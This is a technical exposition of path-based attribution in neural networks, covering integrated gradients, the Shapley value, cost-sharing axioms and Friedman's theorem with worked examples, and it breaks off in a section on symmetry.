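# Axioms for path-based attribution between components of a neural network

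## What it means to attribute one component's value to another

Attribution, in the study of neural networks, means dividing a value that a network computes among the variables that went into it. In the best-known form, these variables are the network's inputs. For example, when a network labels a photograph, an attribution method gives each pixel a number for its part in the label. Attribution can also be applied inside the network, which is a stack of layers that each compute a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's list. Researchers single out components within these layers, such as a neuron, an attention head (a part of a language model that carries information from one word of a text to another), or a feature (a direction in a layer's activation space that they treat as one meaningful variable). Attribution between components means working out how much of a later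 component's value comes from each earlier one.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, want attribution scores so that they can draw a graph of a network and find its working parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the network's computation, with single units as nodes and weighted edges for the causal influence between them. They want circuits to help oversee AI systems, since a faithful circuit may expose steps of reasoning that a model does not put into words. They score every neuron and keep the highest-scoring ones, so a bad score puts the wrong neuron in the circuit. They then test how the model behaves when all the other neurons are set to their average values. On sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject, about a hundred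 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

A ranking of neurons doesn't show how they connect. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives this as the reason to score edges as well, because edges show the route by which several components carry out a computation together across layers. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) scored every pair of features in adjacent layers. They then ran a clustering algorithm on the resulting graph to look for modules, which are groups of features with many strong connections to each other and few to the rest.

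### The quantity to divide

The value of a downstream component is a function $F(z)$ of the upstream activations $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$. In a simple layer, $F$ might be a weighted sum of the $z_j$ followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Attributing the component's value means determining how much of $F(z)$ each $z_j$ accounts for.

A component's contribution is the difference between its actual value and a baseline, written $b$, that stands for its absence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices of baseline, including all zeros, the average over the data, and a sample drawn from the data. The total to divide is then $F(z) - F(b)$.

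If $F$ is linear, with weights $w_j$, the natural attribution to component $j$ is $w_j(z_j - b_j)$. If $F$ is nonlinear, replacing $w_j$ with the partial derivative at the actual point can give attributions that don't sum to the change in $F$. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the example of a firm's import bill, which is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so the bill rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values assigns 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate, a total of 130.5.

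The derivative can also miss a change altogether. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the baseline is 0 and the actual value is 2, the derivative at the actual value is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the change in output from 0 to 1, even though it is the function's only variable.

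### Two senses of "interaction"

The literature uses the word "interaction" for two different things, which are easily confused. Bushnaq and colleagues use it to mean the strength of the edge between an upstream feature and a downstream one. An *edge attribution* is the share of a downstream component's value that is attributed to one upstream component.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, mean something else: a group of inputs interacts when it produces an effect beyond the sum of its parts. That takes at least two upstream components for one downstream component. The part of a change that they produce together, and that none of them produces alone, is a *joint effect*. Their example, apart from a constant that plays no part in the change, is

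$$F(z) = z_1z_3 + 2z_1 - 3z_2,$$

with every variable going from 0 to 1. On its own $z_1$ adds 2 and $z_2$ takes away 3. The variable $z_3$ does nothing on its own, but together with $z_1$ it adds 1.

A list of edge attributions has no entry for the pair. For the list to account for the whole change in $F$, we must assign the remaining 1 to $z_1$, to $z_3$, or partly to each, and the function doesn't determine which. Most of the disagreement over attribution methods is about how to assign it.

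### Cost sharing and the Shapley value

Economists had studied the same division problem for decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) describes a cost-sharing problem in which each agent $i$ demands a quantity $x_i$ of some good, and serving all the demands costs $C(x)$. A cost-sharing method divides this cost into non-negative shares that sum to exactly $C(x)$. In a network, the upstream components correspond to the agents, their activations to the demands, and the downstream activation to the total cost.

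Attribution between network components closely resembles cost sharing but is more general. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes cost sharing as the special case of attribution in which the baseline is zero, the actual values are non-negative and the function never decreases when a variable increases. Activations need not meet these conditions, since one neuron can lower another's activation. Sun and Sundararajan point out that a negative attribution can then make sense where a negative cost share would not.

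Whether a split is fair depends partly on the principle used to judge it. Moulin and Vohra give the example of the post, where rural and urban letters carry the same stamp although they cost different amounts to deliver, while international mail costs more. One principle is that equal demands should be charged equally, and the other is that nobody should pay for costs they did not cause. Interpretability researchers defend their methods with axioms, or formal requirements on a fair division, that derive from the second principle.

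The most famous division rule is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, where an agent either takes part or does not. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, puts it in terms of a queue. Let $v(S)$ be what a group $S$ of players can earn by itself, and let the players arrive in random order, all orders being equally likely. Each player receives whatever their arrival adds to the earnings of those already there, averaged over the orders:

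$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\bigr],$$

where $P_i$ is the set of players who came before $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average.

Shapley illustrates his value with a market for gloves, where a pair is worth one dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. With one owner of a left glove and one of a right glove, whoever arrives second completes the pair, so each gets half a dollar. If a second owner of a right glove joins, the owner of the left glove gets two thirds of a dollar and the other two get a sixth each. Under pure competition, the price of right gloves would drop to zero because there are more of them than left gloves. The Shapley value still gives their owners something, because either right glove would have been enough to make a pair.

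For a network, $v(S)$ is the value of $F$ when the components in $S$ have their actual values, given by $z$, and the rest stay at the baseline $b$. One starts at $b$, switches the components to their actual values one at a time in random order, and averages each component's jump in $F$ over the orders. The jumps in every order add up to $F(z) - F(b)$, so the averages do too.

### Integrated gradients

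An activation does not have to switch over all at once. Suppose one cuts each component's change into many small steps and shuffles the steps of all the components together. At any moment roughly the same fraction of every component's steps will have happened, so the journey from $b$ to $z$ stays close to a straight line. Sun and Sundararajan describe this limit for reasonably smooth functions: as the steps shrink, the average over random orders tends to an integral along the line. Economists call the result the Aumann-Shapley method, and Shapley's 1967 paper already contains it, for a production function of land and labour. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan brought it to neural networks under the name *integrated gradients* (IG):

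$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (z_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\bigl(b + \alpha(z - b)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the actual point, so $b + \alpha(z - b)$ is the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the actual point at $\alpha = 1$. The partial derivative is the sensitivity of $F$ to $z_j$ at each point on the line. The integral averages this sensitivity over the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the change in the coordinate, $z_j - b_j$. For the functions that networks compute, the $\mathrm{IG}_j$ add up to $F(z) - F(b)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

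IG avoids both of the earlier failures. For the function that flattens out, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. For the import bill, IG assigns about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over points on the line. Arora and colleagues used ten points, while Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 calls to the network.

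IG divides a total among the components because they all move together in this formula. If $z_j$ moved alone while the others stayed at their actual values, the integral would reduce to the value of $F$ at the actual point minus its value with $z_j$ back at the baseline, which is the starting point of a different tradition.

### Ablation and patching

Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution, which decomposes one prediction, from a causal effect, which is the change that results from intervening on a variable from outside. Inside a network, anyone can intervene by editing any activation during a computation. *Ablation* means replacing one component's value with a reference value, letting the later layers run as usual, and measuring how the output changes. Common reference values are zero and the component's average over a dataset.

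*Activation patching* takes the replacement value from a run of the same network on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". One runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with a single component overwritten by its saved value, and observes how far the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" move. Repeating this for each component shows which of them matter. A component may carry the facts that the text is in English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing the component disturbs all of these, whereas patching in the Louvre value changes only the landmark. A component's *intervention effect* is the change in output that ablating or patching it actually causes.

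A patch to one component normally affects everything downstream. To measure the effect of a single edge, researchers let the patched value reach only one target component and leave the others as they were. Heimersheim and Nanda call this variant path patching.

The drawback is cost. Every measurement takes its own run of the network, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges at around ten thousand even in GPT-2 Small, a language model that is tiny by current standards. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut: treat the network as if it were linear around the run that receives the patch. The estimated effect of a patch is then the change in the activation times the gradient of the output with respect to it,

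$$(z'_j - z_j)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}(z),$$

where $z_j$ is the activation in that run, $z'_j$ is the value to patch in, and $F$ now stands for the score read off at the end of the network. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for all components at once. For GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, and a prompt of a hundred words or word pieces, Nanda reckoned the speed-up over patching each head at each position at about 30,000 times.

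*Attribution patching* therefore gives a first-order estimate of an intervention's effect and, despite its name, does not divide a value among components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, warn that this estimate can be far off because a linear approximation misses the curvature over a patch of finite size. One remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) presents this use of IG as an efficient substitute for patching each edge separately.

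Cost-sharing theory justifies integrated gradients (IG) as a fair way to divide a total, but circuit researchers often use the same formula to roughly estimate an intervention's effect with little compute. These two uses can require different attribution values, even in very small examples.

### AND and OR

For example, two upstream components might have actual values $z = (1, 1)$ and baseline values $(0, 0)$, and the downstream function might be AND or OR. AND, $F = z_1z_2$, reaches 1 only when both inputs are 1. OR, $F = z_1 + z_2 - z_1z_2$, reaches 1 when at least one input is 1. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual values.

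For AND, the derivative with respect to $z_1$ is $z_2$, which equals $\alpha$ on the straight line and averages one half between 0 and 1. For OR, the derivative is $1 - z_2$, which equals $1 - \alpha$ on the line and also averages one half. IG therefore gives each component 1/2 for both functions. The derivative rises along the line for AND and falls for OR, but averaging removes this difference. The Shapley value also gives each component 1/2, because the second component to switch on adds everything under AND, the first does under OR, and each component comes first half the time. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods always agree on functions of this kind, in which no variable is multiplied by itself.

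Interventions give a different picture.

| Value for either component | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Drop in $F$ when it goes to 0 and the other stays at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in $F$ when it goes to 1 and the other stays at 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change times gradient at the actual point | 1 | 0 |
| Change times gradient at the baseline | 0 | 1 |

Zeroing one component lowers the AND output from 1 to 0 and leaves the OR output at 1. Restoring one component from the baseline leaves AND at 0 and raises OR to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same pair of gates to show that the direction of a patch determines which parts of a circuit an experiment can find. The gradient rows match the intervention rows exactly because each function is linear in either variable alone, so the gap between IG and ablation here is not caused by approximation error. The intervention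 effects also don't add up to the total change of 1, since the two drops sum to 2 for AND and 0 for OR.

Real language models contain something like an OR. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, attention heads that stay mostly idle until a researcher ablates the head that normally does the job, and then take over much of its work. In one measurement they cite, the backup made up for about 70 per cent of what the ablation had removed, so the original head appeared less than a third as important as it was. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls the general problem overdetermination. When several causes are each sufficient for an effect, removing them one at a time can miss all of them.

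Views differ on how to interpret the two scores of one half. Defenders of path methods such as IG can accept them, because the total to divide is 1 and the two components play identical roles. Those who judge attributions by interventions object that a score that is the same for AND and OR doesn't show whether the network needs a component or could do without it. Others would keep the halves and report the joint effect as a separate number, which is positive for AND and negative for OR.

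## The four shared axioms and the family of paths they allow

Defenders of IG and of the Shapley value start from the same four axioms. In the economics of cost sharing, only methods that average over paths from the baseline to the actual point satisfy these axioms. In a neural network, other methods satisfy them too, because raising one activation can lower another, whereas serving a larger demand never lowers a cost.

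### What the axioms require

Let $A_j(z, b, F)$ stand for the share of the total $F(z) - F(b)$ that a method gives to component $j$.

*Implementation invariance* requires the shares to depend only on the function $F$ and not on how a network computes it. If $F(y) = G(y)$ for every $y$, then $A_j(z, b, F) = A_j(z, b, G)$. Economists take this for granted because they work directly with the cost function, but training a network can end at different weights that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues don't want attributions to depend on which weights it reaches. They show that two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate the axiom. Both pass the output score back through the layers using finite differences instead of gradients. When the upstream and downstream components are several layers apart, everything between them counts as implementation, so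 two networks with the same $F$ get the same scores even if the neurons in between are quite different. A circuit researcher may not want this.

*Completeness* requires the shares to add up to the total:

$$\sum_j A_j(z, b, F) = F(z) - F(b).$$

Economists call this budget balance. For activations, it puts the scores in the same units as the activation being explained. If a downstream neuron's activation rises by 1.5, the shares sum to 1.5, and a share of $-0.3$ means that the component lowered the activation by 0.3. Researchers who judge attributions by interventions dispute that scores should add up to the total change.

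*Linearity* requires that, for any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$A_j(z, b, \alpha F + \beta G) = \alpha A_j(z, b, F) + \beta A_j(z, b, G).$$

If a bill consists of freight and storage, dividing each charge separately and adding up the shares must give the same result as dividing the whole bill at once. Sun and Sundararajan defend this requirement by arguing that the choice of procedure should not matter when a system consists of independent sub-processes. In a language model, the attributions for the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris" must equal the attributions for "Rome" minus those for "Paris".

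*Dummy* requires $A_j(z, b, F) = 0$ if $F$ does not depend on $z_j$. In cost sharing, this means that nobody should pay for costs they did not cause. Moulin and Vohra give two methods that it excludes, dividing the bill in fixed percentages and dividing it in proportion to demand. Both satisfy completeness and add up correctly across bills, but they charge an agent even if serving that agent is free. In a network, a neuron with no connections leading to the downstream component gets zero, however active it is.

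These axioms determine the attributions for every function that has no joint effects. Suppose $F(z) = f_1(z_1) + \dots + f_d(z_d)$. By linearity, we can attribute each term separately, and by dummy, the other components receive nothing from $f_j$. By completeness, $z_j$ must then receive the whole change in its own term, $f_j(z_j) - f_j(b_j)$. Sun and Sundararajan prove this as a short lemma. Two methods that satisfy the axioms can therefore differ only in how they attribute joint effects.

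The axioms also explain why the attributions use derivatives. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that linearity and dummy imply that $A_j$ depends on $F$ only through its partial derivative $\partial F/\partial z_j$. If $F$ and $G$ have the same partial derivative in $z_j$, then $F - G$ does not depend on $z_j$, so component $j$ gets zero for $F - G$ by dummy. By linearity, it then gets the same share for $F$ as for $G$.

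### Path methods

A path method collects these derivatives along a route. Let $\gamma(t)$ be a path with $\gamma(0) = b$ and $\gamma(1) = z$. Component $j$ gets

$$A_j^\gamma(z, b, F) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_j'(t)\,dt.$$

Here $\gamma_j'(t)$ is the rate at which component $j$ changes at time $t$. Multiplying it by the partial derivative gives the resulting rate of change in $F$, and the integral adds up these changes along the path. IG uses the straight line, on which every component changes at a constant rate.

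If $F$ has continuous derivatives, any such path satisfies all four axioms:

- Implementation invariance holds because the formula uses only the derivatives of $F$, which are the same for every network that computes $F$.
- Linearity holds because differentiation and integration are both linear.
- Dummy holds because the integral of zero is zero.
- Completeness holds by the fundamental theorem for line integrals, $\sum_j A_j^\gamma = \int_0^1 \nabla F(\gamma(t)) \cdot \gamma'(t)\,dt = F(z) - F(b)$.

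Researchers still use this approach to show that new methods satisfy the axioms. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which accounts for causal dependencies between inputs, has many of its properties because it belongs to the path family. It satisfies some axioms only under extra conditions and violates one from the usual longer list.

A weighted average of path methods also satisfies the four axioms, as long as the weights don't depend on $F$. Such an average is called an *ensemble of path methods*.

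### How much the path matters

The axioms leave a lot of freedom even with two components. Take $F(z) = z_1^2 z_2$, with the baseline at $(0,0)$ and the actual values at $(1,1)$. The total to divide between the components is 1, and the partial derivatives are $2z_1z_2$ and $z_1^2$.

| Path | Share of $z_1$ | Share of $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ moves first, then $z_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $z_2$ moves first, then $z_1$ | 1 | 0 |
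| Average of these two (Shapley) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Straight line (IG) | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If $z_1$ moves first, $F$ stays at zero until $z_2$ starts to move, so $z_2$ gets all the attribution. The reverse order gives it all to $z_1$. On the straight line both components equal $\alpha$, and the shares are $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = 2/3$ for component 1 and $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1/3$ for component 2. On the curved path $z_2 = z_1^k$, component 1 gets $2/(k+2)$, which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, depending on $k$. All of these splits satisfy all four axioms.

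With two components, Green's theorem implies that the shares of $z_1$ on two paths differ by the integral of the mixed derivative $\partial^2 F/\partial z_1 \partial z_2$ over the region between the paths. When this derivative is positive, the path that raises $z_2$ earlier gives more to $z_1$. In the example the mixed derivative is $2z_1$. Its integral over the whole square is 1, which is the difference between the two orders. Its integral over the part above the diagonal is 1/3, which is the difference between moving $z_2$ first and moving in a straight line. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, there is no joint effect and every path from $b$ to $z$ gives the same answer.

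The Shapley value is an ensemble of this kind for any number of components. Each of the $n!$ orders in which $n$ components can switch on gives a path along the edges of the box between $b$ and $z$, and every path has the same weight. For continuous variables, economists call this the Shapley-Shubik method. Sun and Sundararajan proved that this method agrees with IG at every pair of baseline and actual values only if $F$ is a sum of terms in single variables and products in which no variable appears twice, which rules out a term such as $z_1^2z_2$.

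Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the two methods differ even more. Let $F = \min(z_1, z_2)$, with the baseline at $(0,0)$ and actual values $(1, 3)$. On the straight line $z_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so IG gives it the whole change of 1. The Shapley value gives each component 1/2, because whichever moves second raises the minimum from 0 to 1. They admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective", and they object to the Shapley value on practical grounds. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so there are far too many orders to enumerate, and even a single order takes 10,000 calls to the network. The edge paths also pass through mixtures of baseline and actual values that may be unlike anything in the training data.

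### Friedman's theorem

So far this shows only that path methods satisfy the axioms. The economist Eric Friedman studied whether any other methods do. His working paper *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing* showed that every additive cost-sharing method satisfying the dummy axiom is a weighted average of path methods, possibly over infinitely many paths. *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) gave a direct proof of a theorem of this kind.

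The theorem makes several assumptions, which Lundstrom and colleagues set out. The cost function has continuous partial derivatives, costs nothing at zero demand, and never decreases when a demand goes up. The baseline is zero demand, and no agent's share is ever negative. Under these assumptions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy if and only if it has the form

$$A_j(z, 0, F) = \int A_j^\gamma(z, 0, F)\,d\mu^z(\gamma),$$

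where $\mu^z$ is a probability distribution over monotone paths from 0 to $z$. A monotone path is one on which no coordinate ever reverses direction. The theorem doesn't list implementation invariance because a method that takes the cost function as its input satisfies it automatically.

The distribution can change with $z$ but not with $F$, so the same average must work for every cost function. A single path can't always do this, which is why the theorem has to allow averages. For $z_1^2z_2$, the curve $z_2 = z_1^2$ happens to match the Shapley value, which gives each variable half. For $z_1z_2^2$, the Shapley value still gives each variable half, but the curve gives $z_1$ only $\int_0^1 t^4\,dt = 1/5$.

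The reason the theorem holds is easiest to see when demands are whole numbers. Wang proved this version in 1999, and Moulin and Vohra restate it in terms of flows. They draw a grid whose points are all the combinations of demands from zero up to the actual demands, with an arrow wherever one agent's demand rises by one unit. Agent $j$'s share depends only on how the cost changes with $j$'s own demand. It is therefore a weighted sum of the cost increases along $j$'s arrows, with the same weights for every cost function. We can picture each weight as an amount of water flowing along its arrow.

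In the sum of all the shares, the cost at each intermediate point of the grid is multiplied by the water flowing in minus the water flowing out. Completeness requires the sum to be the cost at the final point alone, so inflow must equal outflow at every intermediate point. One unit of water therefore runs from zero to the actual demands. Because shares can't be negative, no water runs backwards along an arrow. Such a flow always splits into streams that each follow one monotone path, and the size of each stream is that path's weight in the average.

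If shares could be negative, water could also flow against the arrows.

### The claim for neural networks

When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced IG, they cited Friedman's theorem and stated that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy the four axioms. They justified applying this cost-sharing theorem to networks with a brief remark that cost sharing corresponds mathematically to attribution with the baseline fixed at zero. Six years earlier, in 2011, Sun and Sundararajan had written only that they "suspect" an analogue of Friedman's theorem holds for attribution, and none of their formal results relied on it.

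Lundstrom and colleagues compared the two settings and found that they differ in every one of Friedman's assumptions.

| | Friedman's cost sharing | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Function | never decreases | can rise and fall |
| Smoothness | continuous derivatives | continuous, but possibly with kinks |
| Baseline | zero | any point |
| Shares | never negative | positive or negative |

The crucial difference is that attribution can't simply forbid negative shares. A network's output can be lower at the actual values than at the baseline, and completeness then makes at least one share negative. Without a ban on negative shares, non-monotone paths satisfy the four axioms as well as monotone ones do.

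The counterexample of Lundstrom and colleagues uses the AND function from before, $F = z_1z_2$, with the baseline now at $(0,0)$ and the actual values at $(1,0)$. The path goes from $(0,0)$ up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. On the way up, $F$ stays at 0 because $z_1$ is zero. On the way across, $F$ rises from 0 to 1, which is credited to $z_1$, and on the way down it falls back to 0, which is credited to $z_2$. The shares are therefore $(1, -1)$. No average over monotone paths can produce these shares, because $F$ never decreases in either variable on the unit square, so monotone paths never give a component a negative share. Here they would give both components zero, since $z_2$ would stay at 0.

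The detour also violates Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of sensitivity(a), which requires that if only one component differs from the baseline and $F$ changes, that component gets a non-zero share. They derived the axiom from completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues note that the derivation works only for monotone paths. For example, let $F = z_1(1 - z_2)$, with the same endpoints and the same detour. $F$ rises from 0 to 1, and only $z_1$ differs between the endpoints. While $z_1$ rises, $z_2$ is 1 and $F$ stays at zero, so $z_1$ gets no credit. $F$ rises only as $z_2$ returns to 0, so $z_2$ gets all of it.

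Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan repeated the mistake in 2020, claiming that path methods are the only ones satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and a further axiom about units of measurement. Lundstrom and colleagues answered with a path that first goes anticlockwise round the unit square and then takes the diagonal to $(1,1)$. Attribution along this path satisfies all of these axioms, but for $F = z_1z_2^2$, which never decreases on the square, it gives the shares $(-2/3, 5/3)$.

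### Non-decreasing positivity

The fix is to restore as much of the ban on negative shares as networks allow. Lundstrom and colleagues call $F$ non-decreasing from $b$ to $z$ if it never falls along any monotone path between them. Their axiom of *non-decreasing positivity* requires that no component gets a negative share in this case. Intuitively, a component can't have contributed to a decrease if moving it towards its actual value never lowers $F$.

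The axiom still allows negative shares for functions that can decrease. In the earlier example $F = z_1z_3 + 2z_1 - 3z_2$, raising $z_2$ lowers $F$, so the axiom doesn't apply and $z_2$ keeps its share of $-3$. The detour to $(1,0)$ violates the axiom because it gives $z_2$ a share of $-1$ for a function that never decreases.

With this addition, Friedman's conclusion holds for networks with continuous derivatives and for any baseline. A method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. The "if" direction is easy because when $F$ is non-decreasing from $b$ to $z$ and a path is monotone, $\partial F/\partial z_j$ and $\gamma_j'$ never have opposite signs, so every share is at least zero.

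For the other direction, Lundstrom and colleagues turn an arbitrary network into a cost function:

1. They show that only the behaviour of $F$ inside the box between $b$ and $z$ matters. If $G$ and $H$ agree there, both $G - H$ and $H - G$ are zero in the box and hence non-decreasing. Neither can receive a negative share, so by linearity both receive zero, and $G$ and $H$ have the same attributions.
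2. They shift the coordinates to put the baseline at zero, and flip those in which the actual value lies below the baseline. Subtracting a constant makes $F$ zero at the baseline.
3. They add a linear term $c_1y_1 + \dots + c_dy_d$, where $y_j$ are the new coordinates. The derivatives of $F$ are bounded on the box, so large enough constants $c_j$ make the sum non-decreasing in every coordinate.
4. Friedman's theorem now applies to the sum and gives an average over monotone paths.
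5. They subtract the linear term again. It has no joint effects, so the axioms fix its shares and every path agrees on them. The average over paths that is left is the attribution for $F$.

For example, the function $F = z_1z_2 - 2z_1$ falls from 0 at $(0,0)$ to $-1$ at $(1,1)$. Adding $2z_1$ leaves $z_1z_2$, which never decreases on the unit square, so Friedman's theorem gives shares $(s, 1-s)$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1. Subtracting 2 from $z_1$'s share to undo the addition gives $(s-2, 1-s)$, which sums to $-1$, the total change in $F$.

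Sun and Sundararajan had already used a similar axiom, conditional nonnegativity, which applies to one variable at a time. If $F$ never decreases in $z_j$ and $z_j$ goes up, the share of $z_j$ can't be negative. They studied multilinear functions, in which no variable multiplies itself. For these functions, this axiom, additivity and a slightly stronger form of dummy allow only averages over the orders in which components switch on, with weights that may depend on the endpoints. So for any given baseline and actual values, even a curved monotone path gives the same shares as some average over switching orders. For $z_1z_2$, the curve $z_2 = z_1^k$ gives $z_1$ a share of $1/(k+1)$, which is also its average share when $z_2$ moves first with probability $1/(k+1)$.

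Non-decreasing positivity is a plausible axiom, but methods that follow hidden-layer activations, such as conductance, may violate it. This is because the activations can reverse direction even when the network's inputs move in a straight line.

### Networks with kinks

Many networks use ReLU, which has no derivative at zero, so the theorem for continuous derivatives doesn't cover them. Lundstrom and colleagues extend it to networks that combine max functions with analytic layers (layers with a convergent Taylor series around every point). This includes ReLU, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(u, 0)$. They prove that the kinks of such a network take up no volume in the box between $b$ and $z$. Suppose a method satisfies the axioms and assigns the network an attribution, and almost all of the method's paths cross the kinks without running along them. Then the attribution is the same average over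 paths that the method uses for smooth functions.

The proof approximates $\partial F/\partial z_j$ from below by smooth functions and integrates each one to get a smooth $F_m$. The difference $F - F_m$ never decreases as $z_j$ increases, so component $j$'s share of $F$ is at least its share of $F_m$. Approximating from above gives the opposite inequality, and both bounds converge to the path average.

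The condition on the paths can fail for IG. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example $F = \max(z_1, z_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The straight line between these points stays on $z_1 = z_2$, where $F$ has no partial derivatives, so IG is undefined. The Shapley value is still defined and gives each component 1/2.

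IG's attributions can jump near a kink in $F$. The 2022 paper uses $F = |z_1 - z_2|$ with the baseline at $(0,0)$ and $z_1 = 1$. IG gives $z_1$ a share of $-1$ if $z_2$ is slightly more than 1 and $+1$ if it is slightly less, although $F$ is close to zero in both cases. The Shapley value doesn't jump, because it gives $z_1$ zero if $z_2$ is above 1 and $1 - z_2$, which is close to zero, if $z_2$ is slightly below 1. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG can't jump like this if the gradient of $F$ changes at a bounded rate, which rules out kinks.

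### What the four axioms allow on their own

Someone who rejects non-decreasing positivity still has the four original axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture that the methods satisfying these four are exactly the ensembles of path methods, monotone or not, in which the length of the paths has an upper limit.

The limit is there because paths can contain loops. For $F = z_1z_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the straight line gives each variable a share of $1/2$, but each clockwise lap of the unit square before the line moves 1 from the share of $z_2$ to that of $z_1$. After $n$ laps the shares are $(1/2 + n, 1/2 - n)$. Lundstrom and colleagues build an ensemble in which the path with $2^k$ laps has weight $1/2^k$ and the direction of the laps alternates with $k$. The laps in each path then add $+1$ or $-1$ to the average share of $z_1$, so the average does not converge.

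They left the conjecture open, and there seems to be no published proof or refutation. For smooth functions, however, a short argument shows that it is false. Take two components going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, let $p$ be the midpoint $(1/2, 1/2)$, and define

$$A_1 = \mathrm{IG}_1 + \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial z_1 \partial z_2}(p), \qquad A_2 = \mathrm{IG}_2 - \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial z_1 \partial z_2}(p).$$

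The extra terms cancel in the sum, so completeness holds. They are linear in $F$ and depend only on $F$. If $F$ doesn't depend on one of the components, the mixed derivative is zero, so the dummy axiom holds too.

This method can't be an average over paths of bounded length. Consider $F_k = z_1 \sin\bigl(k(z_2 - \tfrac{1}{2})\bigr)/k$ for a large number $k$. Its derivative in $z_1$ is at most $1/k$ in absolute value, so a path of length at most $L$ can give $z_1$ at most $L/k$, and so can any average of such paths. This bound shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, but $A_1$ tends to 1 because the mixed derivative of $F_k$ at $p$ is always 1. The extra term is what one would get by circling $p$ in ever smaller squares, ever more often. A square of side $\varepsilon$ needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ laps, with a total length of $4/\varepsilon$, which grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

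The argument needs second derivatives, so it doesn't directly settle the conjecture for ReLU networks. Non-decreasing positivity excludes the method because $z_1/k + z_2 - F_k$ never decreases on the unit square, yet for large $k$ the method gives $z_1$ a share close to $-1$.

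## The case for the straight path: further axioms from cost sharing

The axioms so far allow any average over monotone paths, including IG, the Shapley value and a path that moves one component at a time. Defenders of IG add axioms until only the straight path remains. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) give four sets of axioms that do this for neural networks. Most of the added axioms come from economists who wanted to set fair prices, so it isn't obvious that they suit neurons.

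### Symmetry

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it is the simplest path and because it preserves symmetry. Two components are symmetric in $F$ if swapping their values never changes $F$. *Symmetry preservation* requires equal shares for symmetric components that have the same baseline and the same actual value. For AND, the earlier curve $z_2 = z_1^k$ gives $z_1$ a share of $1/(k+1)$, so it meets this requirement only if $k = 1$, when the curve is the straight line. They stated in 2017 that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. This claim applies only to methods that use a single path, since the Shapley value also preserves symmetry.

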